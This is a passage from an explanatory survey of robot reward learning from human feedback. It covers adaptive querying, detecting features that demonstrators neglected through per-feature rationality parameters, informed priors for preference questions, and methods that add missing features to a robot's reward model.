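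A learner can also ask more about the kinds of situations where it was wrong before. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) does this for robots that must learn which actions have harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase. The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions in groups where new feedback contradicted its earlier predictions. It compares the feedback with its old model because the updated model has already adjusted to the answers. It also asks about at least one situation in every group, so it can't skip a group because its confidence there is high. But it forms the groups from the features it already has, and the method assumes that feedback is always accurate, so it treats every contradiction as an error in the model rather than noise in the feedback.

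### A feature that varies may be unimportant or neglected

The methods so far choose situations, but a robot could instead work out which feature it has learned too little about and ask about that feature by name. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this using the variation between demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot several times how to carry coffee. The cup stays upright each time, but its distance from a nearby laptop ranges from a few centimetres to half a metre. She was evidently paying attention to the cup's angle. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy keeping the cup level.

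The usual Boltzmann model has one β for all her behaviour. Merker and colleagues give every feature its own:

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(x) + β₂θ₂φ₂(x) + … + β_kθ_kφ_k(x)).

Here θᵢ measures how much she cares about feature i, and βᵢ measures how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. The laptop's term, βᵢθᵢφᵢ(x), is zero if she doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) and also if she cares but wasn't attending to it (βᵢ = 0). Each path therefore has the same probability under both explanations, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish them.

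The ambiguity also affects nonzero values. Fixing the length of θ was enough to make both θ and β identifiable when there was a single β, but it isn't enough when each feature has its own. For example, the weights (0.6, 0.8) with β = (4, 3) and the weights (0.8, 0.6) with β = (3, 4) both have length 1 and give the products (2.4, 2.4), so the robot can't tell whether she values the second feature more than the first or merely attends to it more.

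An instruction can break the tie, because asking someone to think about the laptop changes her attention without changing what she wants. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Weight θᵢ | βᵢ before and after the request | Product before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She doesn't care about the laptop | 0 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| She cares but neglected it | 0.8 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 4 |

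To decide which features to ask about, the robot calculates how much each one varies across the demonstrations. Some features vary more than others whatever the demonstrator does, so the raw variance means little. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated demonstrators for each possible subset of features they might attend to, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when she didn't. The robot compares the real variances with these two distributions to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features it classifies as irrelevant to the task.

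The robot then names the doubtful features and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them. When it learns the reward, it uses a low β for those features in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for all other features. The researchers tuned the two values on simulated people, which avoids estimating quantities that the data can't determine.

### The simulation and twelve people

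In the simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table, with one feature each for the laptop, the person, the table and the angle of the cup. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more on the features the robot asked about. The researchers scored each learned reward by the true reward of the 20 paths it ranked highest. When the person had neglected one feature, the robot did better if it asked about the feature the method identified than if it asked about random ones. This held for all four features, and the results came close to those of a robot that knew which feature the person had neglected. The method also did better with two neglected features, though the size of its advantage varied with the pair of features.

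Neglecting the table did little harm because paths that satisfied the other three features often did well on height too, so neglecting a feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour in the situations where the robot learned.

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real arm. Each gave demonstrations after a plain request, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the request but not the method of detecting neglect.

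| Before demonstrating | Average change in normalised reward |
| --- | --- |
| Plain request | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's plan | −0.016 |
| Hearing the doubtful feature named | +0.021 |

The improvement is statistically significant (p < 0.001 against each alternative) but small, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths. It also depends on the different β values. When the robot learned from the same demonstrations without them, naming the feature produced a change of −0.017, no better than a plain request. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which feature to weight, and the robot can't safely assume that people attended to that feature unless it asked them to.

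When the robot named a feature, people became less careful about the others. After it asked about distance from people, the spread between participants in distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as after a plain request. People also disagreed about what the request meant. Some kept a comfortable working distance from the named object, and others went as far from it as they could. The spread in distance from the person rose from 0.022 to 0.099. A robot that pooled these demonstrations and applied the variance test again might conclude that people were still neglecting the feature they had just tried to demonstrate.

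Participants didn't find the task significantly less demanding when the robot named a feature. Five preferred that version, five preferred watching the robot's plan and two preferred the plain request.

### Asking for a choice instead

Someone who struggled to keep a cup away from the laptop while holding it level may struggle again when the robot asks for another demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker and colleagues instead have the robot generate two paths and ask the person which is better.

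Standard active learning would start from what the robot inferred from the demonstrations, including its mistaken belief that the demonstrator doesn't care about the neglected features. The robot would use its first few questions to correct that mistake. The October method instead divides the features into three groups and edits the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. It keeps what the robot learned about well-demonstrated features, makes the prior flat for neglected ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The result, which the paper calls an informed prior, leaves most of the remaining uncertainty in the neglected features, so the ordinary information-gain rule picks pairs of paths that differ in them.

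The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on when she compares the paths. It then sets β to zero for all other features when it interprets her answer.

The experiment used two simulated scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a kitchen utensil near a stove. Each had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. The simulated person neglected each relevant feature and each pair of them in turn, for a total of 20 cases across the two scenes. On average, the informed prior improved the reward by 13.0 per cent over standard active learning after five questions and by 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove scene, when the person had neglected both her distance from the utensil and whether it pointed at her.

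When the simulated person had neglected one feature, telling her what to focus on helped at first, but the results got worse as the questions continued. Her answers kept increasing the neglected feature's weight. Because the weight vector can have a length of at most 1, the other weights had to shrink, and the robot was collecting no evidence about the right balance between them.

Twelve people then answered ten questions per task in the coffee scene, with the informed prior, the explanation, both or neither. The prior and the explanation both improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. The participants' rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly. One participant was unsure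 how much priority to give the named feature over the rest, the same balance the simulated robot had lost.

People who answered questions reported far less physical effort than those who gave demonstrations in the May study (3.8 against 31.7). But the October study supplied the true division of features and started from simulated demonstrations, so it doesn't show how well real people would do if the robot had to use their own demonstrations to diagnose what they neglected.

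### Neglected features and absent ones

A neglected feature is one that the robot can measure but that the person's inputs reveal little about. An absent feature has no term in the robot's reward. Both 2026 papers assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. In their experiments, this list contains every feature in the true reward, so the papers address underdetermination rather than misspecification. The language model removes features from the list but never adds any.

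Suppose the list in the May method left out distance from the person's body, and she demonstrates how to keep the cup away from herself. If the laptop is beside her, the distance to it varies little, so the robot concludes that she was attending to the laptop and has no reason to ask. If the laptop is across the room, the distance varies widely and the robot asks about it. She can then show whether she cares about the laptop, but the robot still can't represent the cup's distance from her body.

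Targeted questions could even make it harder to notice a feature missing from the model. When the robot asks a person to judge two paths only by their distance from the laptop, she will ignore her discomfort at a path that passes close to her if she is cooperative. If she doesn't ignore it, the robot treats her answer as evidence about the laptop, because the model gives every other feature a β of zero. The robot would never choose a pair of paths that differ only in their distance from her body, because the expected gain is zero.

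One of the October demonstrations shows how easily a list of features can be incomplete. The robot carried a knife across a kitchen, and its list included distance from the stove, measured from the centre of the cooktop. Merker and colleagues note that the gripper can pass close to the edge of the stove while the measured distance is still comfortably large. An onlooker would care about the distance to the nearest part of the stove, which the list did not include.

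Watching the robot's plan may be better suited to features the robot lacks. A person who sees the arm swing past her face can object even if the robot has no way to represent the problem. This method partly failed in the May study, where people who watched the plan often misidentified the feature the robot had trouble with. But the study couldn't test the method on missing features, because the researchers told participants all four objectives and the robot could measure each of them.

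### Enlarging the space when confidence is low

Other methods try to add the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) starts from the confidence estimate for physical corrections. If none of the robot's features explains a push, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. She moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from right beside her body to well away from it. A neural network learns to give higher scores to positions earlier in the movement, and its output becomes a new φ in the reward. The robot can then use the original push to learn how much weight to give the new feature.

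The robot asks her about the feature directly, so it doesn't have to guess her reason from more pushes. Later papers differ in who supplies the missing feature or goal. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) studies robots that help a person steer towards a goal. If no known goal explains her steering, the robot gives back control, watches what she does and adds the new goal to its list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alternates between using a language model to propose features that might explain the demonstrations and ordinary reward learning. Merker and colleagues (2026) say that candidate features can be hand-written, learned or machine-generated.

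All of these methods can add a missing feature so that the robot can ask about it. Once the robot's features include distance from the body, information gain becomes useful again, because it can now separate the right objective from the others. But if the robot adds features only when its confidence is low, it will do so only when its current features explain the person's behavior badly. In the four-path kitchen, the robot that measured only efficiency would have asked for help after path B, but the one that also measured distance from the laptop would not have.

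Each expansion makes the next flag less likely, as enlarging any hypothesis space would. A robot that has learned 50 features from its owner has 50 that could substitute for a missing 51st. This is harmless if the 50 cover nearly everything she cares about. Otherwise, the robot is most likely to overlook a missing feature after it has been learning for a long time, when its owner may also have stopped checking.

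A robot that proposes its own features can go wrong sooner. Suppose one of its ten suggestions is right, and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of raising confidence above the threshold and so removing the flag. If the robot tries them in random order and stops when the flag disappears, it will stop at the right one only 45 per cent of the time. It would do better to add every suggestion that removes the flag and then ask questions that distinguish between them, although this enlarges the hypothesis space further.

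A person who teaches a feature by hand knows which feature she means, so she is less likely to supply the wrong one, but her movements can still be ambiguous. If the laptop is beside her, moving the arm away from her body also moves it away from the laptop, and the network could learn either distance. She would need to repeat the movement with the laptop somewhere else, and the robot can suggest that only if it already treats distance from the laptop as a possible explanation.
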